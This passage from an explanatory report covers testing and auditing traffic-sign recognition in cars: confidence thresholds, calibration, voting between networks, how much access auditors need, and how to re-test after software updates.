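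The same error can also occur across frames, as with the overexposed priority sign in GTSRB. A tester needs realistic video to test how readings from different frames are combined, because repeating one photograph gives the same reading every time.

#### Withholding uncertain readings

A third approach is to estimate how certain each reading is and ignore the doubtful ones. Suppose a network misreads 100 of 10,000 signs, and the developer accepts only readings with a certainty score above 0.95. This rejects 400 readings, including 80 of the 100 errors. Of the 9,600 accepted readings, 20 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 1% to about 0.2%. However, the car now gets no reading from 400 signs, 320 of which the network had read correctly.

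This works only if errors tend to have low scores. A black-box tester who receives scores can check how reliable they are by grouping readings with similar scores. About 95% of the readings with a score of about 0.95 should be correct. The tester has to repeat the check for each condition, because a network's scores may be reliable on dry days but too high in rain. Misread images found by a search can also have high scores, as the altered red light in the Nexar test did.

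Disagreement between networks is another sign of uncertainty. In the voting study, when all three networks gave different labels, the majority vote used AlexNet's answer, although AlexNet was the least accurate. Under the same attack, the majority vote made 338 of the most dangerous errors, compared with 48 for the weighted vote on scores. Much of that difference may come from defaulting to AlexNet. A car that reported "no reading" when all three networks disagreed would avoid such errors, provided it then did something safe, such as keeping to the lower of the last confirmed limit and the map's limit.

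### How much access does an auditor need?

Most steps in the invented safety case need evidence that an outsider can't get from queries. Casper, Ezell and colleagues make a similar argument about AI audits in general in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argue that auditors who can only submit queries may miss failures, can't examine parts of a system separately, and learn little about how to fix the problems they find. They recommend giving auditors access to the weights and to information such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

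Results on traffic signs support part of this argument. Woitschek and Schneider's black-box searches misled the network less often than their white-box search did, so an auditor limited to queries would have overestimated its robustness. In the 2023 audit, two of the three requirements could not be checked with queries.

Query-only tests also don't need the manufacturer's permission. An organisation can buy or rent a car and test it, so the manufacturer can't choose the conditions or hold back an unfavourable result. Thatcham's testers could report freely on all three of their cars without access to the software. The ZF, BSI and TÜV researchers had complete access to a network, but it was one they had trained themselves.

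Black-box testing doesn't require suppliers to reveal trade secrets. Every product gets the same inputs and scoring, which makes suppliers easier to compare than when each submits different documents about a different design. Black-box testing also tests the finished product, whereas the weights a developer shows an auditor may differ from those on the car's chip, for example because of rounding.

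Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises or through a controlled connection, so that the weights never leave the company. This weakens the secrecy objection to giving auditors access to the weights. It would also allow a gradient-based search, but the auditor would depend on the developer for access. Such an audit is best combined with black-box tests of cars the auditor has bought independently.

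How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim. Black-box tests are enough to rank products or to disprove a manufacturer's claim with a repeatable failure. But to approve a sign reader that controls a car's speed, an auditor also has to know where the training data came from and whether the test signs were new to the network.

### Testing a software update

An update can invalidate any part of a safety case, so the manufacturer must first work out which parts it affects. If the network's weights change, the old measurements of the classifier are out of date. A new map leaves those measurements valid but changes the map check. A new camera can change the classifier's error rate even if the software stays the same, because the network receives different images.

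UN Regulation No. 156, on vehicle software updates, requires manufacturers to assess whether an update affects anything the type approval covers. ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on retraining, renewed validation and renewed approval, and ISO also calls for periodic re-evaluation of the whole assurance argument. A manufacturer therefore has to review the argument even when it hasn't changed the software, because roads, signs and traffic change.

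An updated network can have higher overall accuracy and still make new errors. Suppose the old network misreads 13 of the 12,630 GTSRB test images and the new one misreads 10. Accuracy rises from 99.90% to 99.92%. But the new network may have corrected 11 of the old errors and made eight errors on images the old one read correctly. If one of those eight is a 30 sign read as 80, the update may have made the car more dangerous. The difference between 11 corrections and eight new errors is also too small to show that the new network is better.

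A tester should therefore run the same images through both versions and inspect every image on which the new one does worse. The comparison needs only labels, so an outside organisation can do it with two cars, or with one car before and after the update.

The comparison doesn't replace a new measurement of the failure rate. For a claim of one error in 10,000 signs, monthly updates would strictly require 12 × 30,000 = 360,000 test signs a year, all of them new if the developer sees the results. An independent body could reduce the number by keeping a test set secret and telling the developer only whether each version passed. It would still have to replace the signs from time to time, because the developer learns a little about them from every pass or fail.
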